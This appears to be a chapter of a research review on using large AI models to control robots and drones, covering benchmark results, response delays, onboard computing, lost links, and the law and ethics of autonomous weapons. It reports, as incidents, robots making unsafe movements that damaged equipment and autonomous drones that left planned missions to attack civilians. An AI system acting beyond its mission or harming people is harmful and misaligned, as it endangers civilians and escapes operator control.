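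Demonstrations lowered the model's success rate on matched attempts from 22.9 per cent to 17.9 per cent when given in pictures and hand positions, and to 12.9 per cent when given in words. If the model already understood the task but lacked precision, a demonstration would have taught it little. It may also have copied positions from the demonstration that were wrong for the new layout.

GPT-6 Astra was better at learning from its own mistakes. The researchers took eight scenes in which it had picked up the right object and tested it again with altered images or controls. It still succeeded in all eight when they turned the pictures upside down, and in four when they reversed the coordinate axes without telling it. In one of those four, it noted after looking through the wrist camera that it had confused forward and back. It had worked out during the task how its coordinates matched the physical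 scene, but eight scenes are too few to say how often this happens.

Results from other tests of direct control vary just as widely. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), an overview of robot agents, reports that a frontier model choosing hand positions completed 92.1 per cent of 800 attempts at tasks that depend on memory, compared with 60.8 per cent for the best trained policy. On ten longer LIBERO tasks, six frontier models completed between 0 and 44 per cent, and GPT-6 Astra performed best.

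Combining approaches looks more promising than choosing one. On ten RoboDojo tasks, *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) reports 26 per cent success for GPT-6 Astra in direct control and 48 per cent in a hybrid set-up. The hybrid raised success at building a tower from 0 to 60 per cent but lowered success at sorting objects from 100 to 60 per cent. These per-task figures are very rough because they rest on five attempts at each task.

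### Trials on real robots

Zhang and colleagues also used GPT-6 Astra to control physical arms, but stopped after it repeatedly chose unreasonable or unsafe movements. Some of these movements damaged equipment, although nobody was hurt. In a simulator, driving a hand into the table would only waste one attempt. From the trials they kept, they judged that the model interpreted the tasks more reliably than it carried them out safely.

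The real-robot results for A2-MEAS are much better than those from the household challenge, but they measure different things. In one set of trials, the A2-WLA policy completed 139 of 240 attempts (57.9 per cent) at 12 tabletop tasks, including sorting food waste, slicing a cucumber and packing a parcel. π0.5 completed 64 (26.7 per cent). Liang and colleagues switched off high-level feedback and correction for these trials to make the comparison fair, so the improvement comes from a better policy, trained separately for each task, and is not evidence that reasoning helps. Even this policy completed only 4 of 20 attempts at fetching eye drops or medicine and putting them back.

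The researchers enabled correction for the coffee task. They tested two steps at which the robot often had to recover from a missed grasp: taking the filter from its rack and setting it on the cup, and removing it afterwards. Each trial started after the robot had failed and moved back. The policy completed the first step in 14 of 100 trials and the second in 8 when it just tried again, compared with 94 and 82 when it used an adapter.

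These are the largest gains from correction reported in this group of studies, and the better result is close to the 96 per cent repair rate in the earlier 50-skill mission example. But the coffee trials cover only two steps with a single kind of object, for which the adapter had trained on recorded corrections. The adapter was also lighter than the one in the misaligned-filter example. It took in the current observations and up to 64 earlier states, and had no separate input for MetaBrain's instruction. The trials most directly support the claim that a policy can learn to use the history of its own failure. They provide much less evidence about whether a language model's diagnosis accounted for the gains.

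### Reasoning, perception or movement

On household and tabletop jobs with fixed goals, most failures now come from movement. Larchenko and colleagues reviewed failed attempts at ten tasks from 2025 and 2026 and divided each failure among its causes. Poor dexterity, mostly inaccurate picking up and placing, accounted for 29.8 failed attempts in 2025 and 32.2 in 2026. Failures from doing things in the wrong order fell from 13.0 to 6.7. Dexterity failures may have held steady partly because robots now get far enough to attempt the difficult grasps.

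The team reduced the ordering errors by cutting misleading moments from the training data, not by improving the reasoning. The 2025 data included the moments after each demonstration had succeeded, when the operator was still moving the robot, and these had taught the policy to stop early. The team had also redrawn the stages of each task to match what the demonstrators were doing, which may have helped.

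GPT-6 Astra's failures look similar, although its strengths are different. In the same challenge, it had trouble with pouring and other fast movements, placed objects imprecisely and knocked things over. The positions it received were almost perfect, so poor measurement of where things were can't explain these errors. The cause is less certain in RoboDojo, where the model had to judge distance from ordinary pictures. Zhang and colleagues say they can't tell from their results whether the failures came from a poor understanding of physics, poor perception or a clumsy interface.

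Perception still causes separate failures, often because the robot misjudges whether an action has worked. GPT-6 Astra sometimes got stuck in a loop when a job looked finished but wasn't. Learned policies can also fail when a familiar object is in an unfamiliar place. Larchenko's team scored 0.757 on cooking bacon in 2025 but zero in 2026. In seven of the ten new versions, the tray was on a lower shelf of the fridge, about 41 centimetres below its position in the demonstrations. The lower position probably contributed, but the other three versions failed too.

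A robot can't recover from some failures, however well it plans. In the A2-MEAS trials, a cart tipped over and the robot couldn't right it, and a lamp fell into a gap between pieces of furniture. A2-MEAS could also satisfy most of a goal without completing it. When storing food, it averaged a Q-score of 0.84 but completed one attempt in ten.

These tests require little mission-level reasoning because the goals don't change partway through a task. MAGMA-Bench changed goals mid-task but included no physical work, and the failures there came from losing track of the mission. A robot in the flooded town would have to handle physical work and changing goals at once, and neither benchmark measures how these problems combine.

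Given these results, the third step of the argument about oversight depends less on robots lacking human-like reasoning and more on their being unable to use it reliably in the physical world. This also limits how much an operator's advice can help. If the operator tells the robot to lift the ring and realign it, that is the same instruction MetaBrain produces, and the policy may be just as unable to carry it out. To complete the job, the operator would often have to steer the arm themselves or send someone to pick up the lamp.

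## Speed, onboard computing and lost links

In the BEHAVIOR Challenge, the simulation paused while GPT-6 Astra worked out its next program. A real drone keeps flying while it waits for an answer, and a person crossing the road keeps walking. A model that reasons well in a data centre may be no help to a moving robot, because it answers too late, won't fit on the robot's computer, or can't be reached when the radio link fails.

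### How often a robot has to decide

Different parts of a robot's software have very different deadlines. The table shows how far a drone flying at 15 metres a second travels between decisions. The first two intervals come from Gammelli and colleagues' figures for a small drone, and the other two are rough assumptions.

| Decision | Time between decisions | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the drone's balance | 0.005 seconds | 7.5 centimetres |
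| Update the path around obstacles | 0.1 seconds | 1.5 metres |
| Choose the next skill | 5 seconds | 75 metres |
| Reconsider the mission | 1 minute | 900 metres |

A model that takes five seconds to answer is a thousand times too slow to keep the drone level and 50 times too slow to steer it around a tree, but fast enough to choose which pylon to inspect next. Learned policies are much quicker. The one Larchenko and colleagues built for the 2026 challenge took 116 milliseconds to produce 30 movements, enough for about a second of motion.

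### What a five-second answer costs

Suppose an inspection drone is following a power line at 15 metres a second and sends a large model a picture of a cracked insulator. The model's reply, that the crack needs a closer look, arrives five seconds later, when the drone is 75 metres further on. The drone can turn back, using some extra battery power. But if the model had to decide whether the drone should fly past a crane that may be about to swing, the drone could reach the crane before the reply arrived.

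In that case the drone needs the answer early enough to brake before it reaches the crane:

d = vt + v²/2a

Here d is the distance at which the camera shows the crane clearly, v is the drone's speed, t is the answer time and a is how hard the drone can brake. If d is 40 metres and a is 5 metres per second squared, the drone can fly at 17.7 metres per second when the answer takes half a second, but only 7 metres per second when it takes five seconds.

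Sodre, Barcelona and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Query and Temporal Reliability of Vision-Language Models as copilots*, measured how late answers from vision-language models affected a simulated indoor drone. A simple controller, running 30 to 50 times a second, kept the drone stable and on its route, while a vision-language model gave occasional advice, for instance when a route marker was damaged. The drone could stray about 2.5 metres and still recover, so at half a metre a second it had about five seconds to get an answer. The researchers ran three models on both a desktop computer and a laptop with a weaker graphics chip.

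| Model | Desktop: answer time | Desktop: missions completed | Laptop: answer time | Laptop: missions completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moondream (1.8 billion parameters) | 0.7 s | 95% | 2.4 s | 80% |
| LLaVA-Llama3 (8 billion) | 3.3 s | 100% | 11.5 s | 40% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision (11 billion) | 3.3 s | 100% | 31.4 s | 31% |

The two larger models completed every mission when they answered within five seconds and fewer than half when they didn't. Changing the computer barely affected how often their replies had the required format, so delay is the most likely explanation. The small model's 80 per cent completion rate is weaker evidence of its reasoning than it seems, because only 16.5 per cent of its replies on the laptop had the right format and the controller discarded the rest. The controller probably completed many of those missions with little help from the model, in which case a model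 that contributed almost nothing did less harm than a better one that answered late.

Some jobs have no such deadline. *Fine-Grained Generative Hallucination Detection and Correction for Aerial Image Captioning* (2026) describes software that checks and corrects written descriptions of aerial photographs. The paper notes that answers within a few seconds are fast enough for surveillance and disaster assessment, where a drone takes pictures at intervals and operators read the descriptions.

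### Fitting a model on board

A model's parameters are the numbers it learned in training, and the computer must hold them in memory to run it. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, needs

70 billion × 4 bits = 280 billion bits = 35 GB

before it does anything. It then needs more memory for the images and text it is working on. The extra can be substantial, as the figures in *Fine-Grained Generative Hallucination Detection and Correction for Aerial Image Captioning* show. An 8-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits, which takes up 16 GB by itself, used about 19 GB, and a 1-billion-parameter model used about 5 GB instead of 2.

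Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Onboard Lightweight LLM Reasoning for Human-Aware Safe UAV Navigation*, chose a computer that a small drone could carry, Nvidia's Jetson Orin NX, which has 16 GB of memory, weighs about 180 grams and draws 25 watts. The 70-billion-parameter model would need more than twice that much memory, even without the navigation software. Their own language model had only half a billion parameters, but their system still didn't fit on a smaller Jetson with 8 GB, because the programs for vision and for tracking the drone's position also needed memory.

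A model that fits in memory may still be slow. A standard language model reads all its parameters from memory to produce each token (a word or part of a word). A larger board that could hold the 35 GB and read 200 GB a second would take 0.175 seconds per token, or 17.5 seconds for a 100-token answer. The inspection drone would fly more than 260 metres in that time. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which makes them faster but doesn't reduce the memory they need. On the Jetson, Cai and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter model fitted but took more than 3.3 seconds per query, while a half-billion-parameter model took about 0.8 seconds.

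Power also limits onboard computing. *Onboard AI Constraints and Limitations*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that onboard chips do orders of magnitude fewer calculations than data-centre chips, and that stronger chips need larger, heavier batteries. For example, a drone that uses 200 watts to stay in the air could fly for 30 minutes on a 100-watt-hour battery. A 25-watt computer would cut the flight to about 27 minutes and a 300-watt one to 12, without counting the extra weight.

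A model that fits a computer's memory and power limits may still fail to run on it. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026) reports tests of small models that make mission decisions for drones. The best of four decision models scored 77.65 per cent on UAVBench, a set of drone problems. When the researchers moved the four to a drone's computer, three never answered a question, each for a different reason unrelated to size. The researchers compared two models on a Mac and the drone's computer. These ran roughly 12 to 17 times slower on the drone's computer, and moving the same model file changed some of its answers.

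### Calling a larger model over the radio

Running the model in a data centre removes the memory limit but makes the robot depend on its connection. In *Cloud, Edge, or Split?*, Azimi, Farahani and colleagues (2026) ran a very small vision-language model on a Jetson and on a server. Each answer took 2.76 seconds on the Jetson and 0.72 seconds on the server, not counting transmission. The server therefore gives a faster answer only if the photograph reaches it within about two seconds. For a 5 MB photograph, that requires a connection of about 20 megabits a second.

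The researchers used a recording of a real 4G connection to estimate the speeds a drone might get. The connection averaged 65 megabits a second in its best stretch and 2.1 in its worst, when it sometimes dropped to zero. At 2.1 megabits a second, the photograph would take 19 seconds to send.

A compromise is to process the picture on the drone and send the resulting numbers to the server, which generates the answer. The computing took 2.09 seconds. For a square picture, the drone would send 626,688 numbers, or about 10 megabits at 16 bits each, which would take nearly five seconds on the weak connection. That is better than sending the photograph, but running the whole model on the drone would be faster than either.

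Field radios can be slower still. Cai and colleagues had a link of about 100 kilobits a second, so one small picture took about eight seconds to send, and the online models they timed added an average of 1.6 to 2.8 seconds. A drone could instead send a written report of a thousand characters in less than a tenth of a second, but the report would contain only what the drone's own software had recognised. If that software had no label for a clinic's dark windows, the report to the remote model would leave them out.

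A link may also fail completely because a flood has cut power to the masts, a building blocks the signal or an enemy jams it, so the robot needs a fallback. Larchenko and colleagues built one for their GPT-6 Astra agent. After three late answers in a row, or an error from the online service, the learned policy took over for the rest of the attempt. But the team had given the agent those tasks because the learned policy did badly at them, so the fallback kept the robot moving without replacing the agent's reasoning.

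The ground robot in the flooded town would do better with a conventional planner on board, which could still find a way around a closed road if the link failed. But the robot couldn't ask a remote operator about the crowd, because the operator would normally depend on the same link as the remote model.

Another idea is to move the AI agent before the link fails. *Computing on the Fly* (2026), a report on drone computing, describes a hypothetical wildfire-monitoring agent that starts on a ground station, transfers to a drone for the flight and later moves to a nearby server to process its data. The report warns that attackers could tamper with the agent during a transfer. The drone would also need enough memory to run the agent, so the limits of onboard computing would remain.

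### GovAI's forecast for drones

GovAI's November 2026 paper on general-purpose AI and drone autonomy considers these limits where an enemy disrupts internet and cloud access. It compares current models with human drone operators on ability and speed, and weighs the computing the models need against a drone's limits on size, weight and power. Small models answer quickly but can't handle many complex battlefield decisions. Large models can make such decisions in context, but they are too slow for many fast tasks and have not yet proved reliable in changing conditions. They also need heavier chips that draw more power, so GovAI expects sophisticated autonomy to appear first on drones that use outside computers and on small numbers of large, expensive machines.

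The paper estimates that systems as capable as today's frontier AI will not fit in the memory of most drones for at least one to three years. Today's frontier models are too large, so the estimate is for smaller future models that match their capability. It assumes that current hardware constraints remain and that models keep becoming more efficient at the recent rate.

An example with invented numbers shows how the wait depends on that rate. Suppose today's best performance takes 500 GB of memory, and that requirement halves every six months. A large drone with 50 GB to spare needs a tenfold reduction, or about 3.3 halvings, which takes 20 months. A small drone with 10 GB needs a fiftyfold reduction, which takes 34 months. If each halving takes a year instead, both waits double.

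GovAI says the estimate covers only when drones could carry such a model. Using the model effectively would also require it to perform better at drone tasks and answer faster. A model may match today's best models on general tests and still take 17 seconds to reply when run from a drone's memory. Because AI models remain brittle in unpredictable surroundings, GovAI advises the US military to keep training many drone pilots for the foreseeable future.

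The model also has to be available to whoever builds the drone. According to GovAI, the leading American AI companies keep their models' parameters private, put little effort into making them run outside data centres, and may refuse to allow them in combat zones, where an enemy could steal them. The best models with downloadable parameters are Chinese, so the US military may have to choose between those and weaker American ones.

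### Pairing a slow reasoner with a fast policy

Engineers usually handle the speed problem by dividing the work. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* describes a planner that chooses and revises subgoals while separate policies control movement as fast as the body requires. The robot stays upright and avoids obstacles while the planner is working, so a late decision doesn't by itself cause a crash.

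The weakness is that the plan describes the world as it was when the planner last received a picture. Suppose the robot in the flooded town asks how to get past the crowd, and the model tells it to use a gap on the left. If gaps close at random after an average of ten seconds, the chance that this one is still open after t seconds is

e^(−t/10)

That is 61 per cent after five seconds and 37 per cent after ten. A five-second delay hardly matters for a bridge that stays closed for hours. A slow reasoner is therefore well suited to decisions that depend on facts lasting much longer than its answer time, such as a cancelled order or a broken refrigerator. Most mission-level decisions are of this kind.

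Delay can also occur before the model starts work. When Larchenko and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol monitor their learned policy, it reviewed the robot's progress every ten simulated seconds, so a new problem could go unexamined for that long. Each review had to cover the previous 30 seconds, because ten seconds was too short to show that the robot was repeating the same failed grasp.

The simplest remedy is to slow down. The software that Sodre and colleagues tested slowed the drone while it waited for an answer and recorded its position, so that it could return to the place the answer was about. Slowing down suits a robot that can safely stop, but not a fixed-wing aircraft, which has to keep moving to stay in the air. A planner can also attach a condition to its advice, such as using a gap only if it is still two metres wide. The robot's fast perception can then check the width on arrival,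 but this check covers only the conditions the planner included.

Engineers can also have the model do its reasoning in advance. In the system by Cai and colleagues, a language model decides once for each category of object whether it moves and how much room the drone should give it. The drone stores these answers, checks its cameras ten times a second, and applies the stored answer when it detects such an object. In simulated flights through a town, this reduced collisions from 1.35 to 0.45 per run. But the software looked only for people, cars and trucks, and the answers for all of them were in memory before take-off. The language model never ran during these flights, so the result supports using stored judgements but doesn't show how well the system would handle a new kind of object.

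Models can prepare for more complicated jobs by writing programs. Anthropic describes Drone-Bench, a test of whether AI agents can program a drone for a simple surveillance task. Its developers also considered letting the models steer the drone step by step, with commands such as "go forward 3m". They explain in *should we be worried about how good ai is getting at coding*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that this made the drone far too slow to follow anyone and that the models steered badly.

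*Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took this approach further with a system called RAX. A general-purpose model practises a task on the robot and turns what worked into a program that handles perception, planning and control. The program can then run quickly without calling the model for every movement. RAX beat the strongest earlier systems by an average of 37.4 points on five simulated benchmarks, so the gain in speed need not reduce performance.

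When a RAX program can't interpret the scene or find a plan, it raises an error labelled "Unsure" and returns control to the model. The robot is therefore fast in situations that resemble its practice, but has to wait for the slow model when something unforeseen happens. If the model runs in a data centre, the robot also needs a working link at that moment. A program that misreads the scene without raising the error won't call the model at all.

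### The time allowance in BEHAVIOR

The 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge allows a team's system up to 600 seconds for each reply, within a total budget of one second per simulated step. It set these limits in a clarification of 9 October. According to the challenge's *Evaluation and Rules*, the simulator waits for each reply before it moves on.

Larchenko and colleagues give the simulator's rate as 30 steps per simulated second, so a system allowed one second of computing per step can run 30 times slower than real time. The time budget for the longest task is consistent with this. It is about 10.85 hours, or 39,060 seconds, which allows 39,060 steps, or 21.7 minutes of simulated time. The step limit is one and a half times the average length of the human demonstrations, so the demonstrations must have averaged about 14.5 minutes. This is close to the 14 minutes that Larchenko and colleagues reported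 for the longest tasks of 2025.

The budget also has to cover the simulator's own work. With the official cameras, the organisers' test computer ran about 13.5 steps a second, or 0.07 seconds per step, which leaves about 0.93 seconds per step for the team's system. In the longest task, a team could spend the full 600 seconds on a reply about 60 times. In the simulation, one thirtieth of a second passes between a reply and the next step, whereas in 600 seconds of real time the inspection drone would fly nine kilometres.

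Teams didn't have to use all this time. The median attempt by the GPT-6 Astra agent took 38 minutes, about 17 times longer than the activity it simulated. This delay might only be tiresome in an empty kitchen, where the plates stay put while the robot stands still, but it would be a serious problem if a pan were burning or someone else were cooking. The ranking doesn't account for this delay, because the rules measure only simulated time, which they use to break ties.

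The rules are also lenient about lost links. If a team's system disconnects, the organisers' software tries to reconnect up to three times while the simulation stays on the same step. The lost time counts against the budget, but nothing in the kitchen changes.

A ground robot that moves at walking pace can tolerate more delay than these comparisons suggest, provided it calls the slow model only for mission-level decisions. If the medicines can spend 90 minutes out of refrigeration, the robot in the flooded town could stop six times to reason for a minute each and use less than 7 per cent of that time. Its driving software would still have to brake for a child without waiting for the model.

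## Judgement and context in military missions

In war, an enemy tries to deceive machines, whereas nobody in the flooded town gains by misleading the delivery robot. A wrong decision in war can also kill someone. War may therefore seem to demand a kind of reasoning that other missions don't.

Much military work doesn't involve using force. *Chasing True AI Autonomy* (Goncharuk, 2025) reports that nearly 47 per cent of Ukraine's missions with ground robots involved delivering supplies or evacuating the wounded. A robot carrying a stretcher has to deal with closed roads and lost radio links, much like a civilian robot delivering insulin, although it may do so under fire. Civilian robots also have to judge what people intend, as when a delivery robot has to work out why a crowd is standing in the road. Using force places a special demand on that judgement, because a weapon that misreads a crowd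 may kill people who posed no threat, while a delivery robot that makes the same mistake usually only loses time.

### Recognising an object and judging intent

A camera may show a man kneeling beside a road with a metal object in his hands. He could be mending a water pipe or burying a mine, and the picture might look the same either way. To tell which, an observer would need to know things outside the picture, such as whether a nearby village has lost its water supply or whether soldiers use the road.

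In the Carnegie Endowment paper *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) finds that image-recognition software recognizes fixed categories of military equipment and personnel reasonably well. It has more trouble with decisions that depend on context, such as telling a working vehicle from a wrecked one or a combatant from a civilian. Deception also makes recognition harder. Both sides in Ukraine use inflatable and plywood decoys, and US Marines once fooled an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes.

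High accuracy offers less protection than it seems to when civilians greatly outnumber fighters. Suppose a system flags a share h of the fighters it sees, wrongly flags a share f of the civilians, and works in a place where a share q of the people are fighters. The share of flagged people who are civilians is then

f(1 − q) ÷ [f(1 − q) + hq]

A system with h = 0.95 and f = 0.05 flags 95 per cent of fighters and 5 per cent of civilians. If one person in 100 is a fighter, 84 per cent of the people it flags are civilians, compared with 5 per cent if half are fighters. The same calculation applies to soldiers, but they can make fewer mistakes by using context, such as knowing that it's market day.

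### Commander's intent and the law

Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and the situation that should exist when it ends. Commanders provide it so that subordinates can act sensibly when the plan no longer fits the situation. Suppose a platoon has orders to hold a bridge so that an aid convoy can cross. If the convoy takes another road, the platoon is still under orders to hold the bridge, but a lieutenant who knows the purpose can ask whether to guard the other road instead.

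A machine following intent would therefore need to record both each goal and the reason for it. MAGMA-Bench tested whether planners could follow changes that users stated in words, but inferring an unstated change is harder. Goncharuk, who runs a company that develops autonomous systems, thinks machines are more than five years from interpreting a commander's intent, which he calls thinking "that only humans do today". He still urges developers to aim to build machines within five years that choose their own missions.

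An action can serve the commander's intent and still be illegal. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, places three main duties on an attacker. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets them out, and customary law applies their core to states that haven't joined the protocol.

| Duty | What it requires | What the attacker must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Attack only combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. | Whether a person's behaviour amounts to taking part |
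| Proportionality | Do not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage expected. | How much the attack would achieve, and how much harm that could justify |
| Precaution | Do everything feasible to verify the target and limit harm to civilians. Cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. | What is feasible with the time and information available |

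Proportionality is especially hard to turn into a calculation because there is no common unit for comparing the value of a radar station with a number of lives. Lawyers ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, these duties bind the people who use a weapon and can't be transferred to the weapon.

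### Surrender, a shovel and an old order

Suppose a soldier puts down a rifle and walks toward a drone with both hands raised. The law forbids attacking someone who clearly shows an intention to surrender, provided the person commits no hostile act and doesn't try to escape. Software could learn that raised hands signal surrender, but the law also protects a wounded soldier who can lift only one arm, or who is unconscious and can't signal at all.

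A soldier could realistically try to surrender to a drone. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report from the Washington research centre CSIS, opens with a captured Russian soldier who had seen only drones on the battlefield until he surrendered. A human pilot who notices someone giving up can hold fire and call for troops. An unsupervised drone would need to notice the attempt itself and have an alternative to attacking, since it can't take a prisoner.

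Suppose a farmer is walking along a field at dusk with a long tool. If the software mistakes a shovel for a rifle, a better camera may solve the problem. But even if the software identifies the object correctly, a farmer with a shovel could be going to clear a ditch or bury a mine, and a farmer with a rifle could be guarding sheep from thieves.

Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, uses Red Cross guidance to show how much the law asks here. A civilian takes a direct part in hostilities only if an act passes three tests:

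- It is likely to harm a side's military operations, or to kill, injure or destroy people or things that the law protects.
- It would cause that harm directly, in one step.
- Its purpose is to help one side in the conflict at the expense of the other.

Burying a mine on an army's route passes all three tests. Clearing a ditch fails the first, and growing food that soldiers later eat fails the second. Shooting at a sheep thief may injure someone, but it fails the third because it has nothing to do with the war. A camera alone can't show whether an act passes the third test, because that depends on why the farmer is acting.

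The law's default is to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt. A machine could follow this rule by holding fire whenever its identification of a person was uncertain. It would then spare most civilians, but also many fighters out of uniform, and a commander losing troops to those fighters would be tempted to lower the threshold for firing.

In the third case, a commander orders a strike on a school that the enemy is using as a headquarters. Two days later the officers have left and forty families are sheltering inside. An object counts as a military objective only if attacking it offers a definite advantage at the time, so the school is no longer a valid target, even if a machine identifies the building correctly. The attacker must cancel the strike, which would now achieve nothing and could kill dozens of people.

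This resembles the second clinic's cancelled order, except that there may have been no message. The weapon would have to detect laundry at the windows and relate it to the purpose of a two-day-old order. If the weapon has no radio link, a commander who learns about the families can't call it back.

### The argument for human understanding

Critics of autonomous weapons make two claims that people often treat as one. The first is that machines can't make the judgements that military missions require well enough. The second is that a person must make those judgements, no matter how well a machine could make them.

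In his 2012 article *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, the roboticist Sharkey argues that a computer can carry out only procedures that someone can specify in full, and that nobody has a definition of a civilian precise enough to turn into a program.

This is no longer a good account of what software can do. Neural networks learn from examples without a written definition, and a current general-purpose model can reason about how the three tests apply to a description of the farmer. But Sharkey's point still matters for checking such software, because without a precise definition engineers can't verify that a network has learned the right rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule for the coloured-grid puzzle fitted all the examples provided but gave the wrong answer on a new one.

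Asaro, a philosopher of technology, puts more weight on the second claim. He separates the empirical question of whether a machine could make acceptable decisions about killing from the moral question of whether it should. In his view, the legal principle of distinction requires an attacker to consider the lives at stake before acting, not just to classify people as combatants or civilians. A killing that nobody has considered is therefore arbitrary, even if the victim was a lawful target. A hurried person approving targets from a list wouldn't satisfy him either, because that person has no real chance to deliberate.

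The Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) describes an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention after someone activates it. Its concern is that the user can't determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when and where. In the case of the school, the families arrived after the weapon was launched, so the person who launched it never judged the attack that took place. Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, also objects on moral grounds that a machine isn't alive and so can't understand the value of the life it ends.

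### Arkin's reply

The best-known reply is *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, a 2013 essay by Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Arkin compares machines with soldiers as they actually behave. Soldiers kill civilians out of revenge, fear and frustration, or because they misread what is in front of them. A machine doesn't get angry when a soldier on its side dies, and it needn't fire to protect itself, so it can wait when it's unsure.

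One of Arkin's examples is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. The crew believed a fighter was diving toward them, although the ship's computer showed the aircraft climbing. Arkin attributes the mistake to people's tendency under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. He argues that if machines broke the law less often than soldiers, using them would save civilian lives and might even become a moral duty.

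Recent drone attacks in Ukraine show that having a person at the controls doesn't guarantee humane judgement. Kyiv Independent's *Russia's short-range drone strikes cause over 3,000 civilian casualties in Ukraine* cites United Nations monitors, who counted at least 395 civilians killed and 2,635 injured in these strikes between February 2022 and April 2025. The monitors documented operators deliberately attacking people who were driving, cycling or walking outdoors. Human Rights Watch's *Russia Uses Drones to Target Civilians in Alarming Development* (2025) describes a drone that dropped a munition beside a woman on a bicycle and kept filming as she rode away, bleeding.

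But these attacks don't show that machines would do better. The pilots could see whom they were attacking, and a force that wants to terrorise civilians could send a machine instead. A pilot can at least refuse an order. Arkin acknowledges that armed forces may be reluctant to let robots do so. His argument is strongest for forces that want to obey the law but break it under stress.

Arkin's claims are also more modest than his critics sometimes suggest. He expects machines to outperform soldiers only in narrow situations, which he calls "bounded morality", and says this will happen "not soon and not easily". He says one unsolved problem is recognising people who are out of the fight, such as the wounded, and he supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards.

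In a later article, Arkin lists missions he considers suitable, including clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding the edge of a demilitarised zone. Clearing rooms is a surprising choice, because a room, though small, may contain a family or a soldier trying to surrender. Limiting where a weapon operates therefore doesn't necessarily make its decisions easier.

Arkin and Sharkey both think that present machines can't make the necessary judgements across a whole battlefield. They disagree mainly about the future, because Arkin doesn't think this limit is permanent. Arkin and Asaro disagree about whether a human has to make each decision. Asaro thinks one does, and he denies that counting violations is enough to decide who should make it. Test results could eventually settle Arkin's dispute with Sharkey, but not his dispute with Asaro, who would reject even a machine that never made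 a mistake.

### Later answers

Philosophers have since tried to defend such weapons without assuming that only the total number of deaths matters. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, rely on just war theory, under which benefits to some people don't simply cancel out wrongs to others. They argue that the central question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly, and that some autonomous weapons could meet this standard.

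*Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* answers the objection from dignity more directly. It proposes that a weapon meets a basic standard of respect if it acts as a responsible combatant would, by attacking only when militarily necessary, sparing civilians and minimising incidental harm. The paper leaves open whether any machine can do this. Its proposal also makes respect a matter of outward behaviour, which Asaro disputes.

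In *Robots and respect* (2016), Sparrow accepts that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in certain restricted settings is stronger than earlier critics had admitted. He still thinks such targeting is wrong because it fails to respect the humanity of the enemy. *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023) argues that systematic killing by machine dehumanises its targets and also weakens moral restraint in those who authorise it, so removing anger from the battlefield may also remove some inhibitions.

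The empirical side of the dispute still lacks a good test. A useful one would give soldiers and machines the same situations, information and time, and have lawyers judge their decisions without knowing who made them. Some material for such a test now exists. *Navigating International Humanitarian Law in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* (Puscas, 2026) describes a collection of realistic scenarios from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, which examines how autonomous weapons could comply with the law.

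### What armies have fielded

In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a CSIS report from April, Bondar (2026) judges that Russia has probably already used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. The judgement rests partly on Ukrainian examinations of drones recovered in October and November 2025, which had no means of communicating with an operator. Russia has kept developing and deploying the V2U despite civilian casualties.

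Bondar also cites a reported attack in May 2025, in which seven V2Us left their planned mission after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. If no person was involved, this was a clear case of machines choosing a target that their operators hadn't. But a person may have been involved, because V2Us recovered that June and July still carried communication equipment. Later V2Us are better evidence that Russia removed the operator, although they show little about how well the drones choose targets.

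A better-documented attack took place in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a *New York Times* investigation in which Ukrainian officials and experts concluded that a fully autonomous Russian drone had killed three civilians at a petrol station. Ukraine is a party to the war, and the published photographs don't show the wreckage of that drone. But the newspaper's reporters saw two similar drones, and investigators detected no radio signals from the attacking group of drones.

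On this account, people sent the drone to the petrol station and it chose the final target there. The news site The Insider reports that the drone missed that target because it failed to get around a nearby building. The deaths are therefore not clear evidence of a failure of machine judgement, since people chose a place where civilians were likely to be and the drone then failed at steering. If it had flown perfectly, it would still have attacked a petrol station in a city.

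Ukraine has moved more cautiously. In March 2025, CSIS described Ukrainian drones as partly autonomous, with software helping them to navigate and recognise targets while people decided whether to attack. Even an assault near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024, which used only uncrewed machines, relied on remote operators. By August 2026, Ukraine was testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently, according to the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, quoted by Meduza. UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), a Ukrainian news report from September, still concludes that AI can't fully replace the operator.

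Steckler finds that drone autonomy in the United States is improving but still needs significant involvement from pilots. The US military mostly uses AI to help people process intelligence, choose targets and manage supplies. Software that combines images with reasoning in language might help with the farmer or the school, but it is still largely confined to simulations and demonstrations. This fits GovAI's finding that the models able to make such decisions are too large and slow for most drones.

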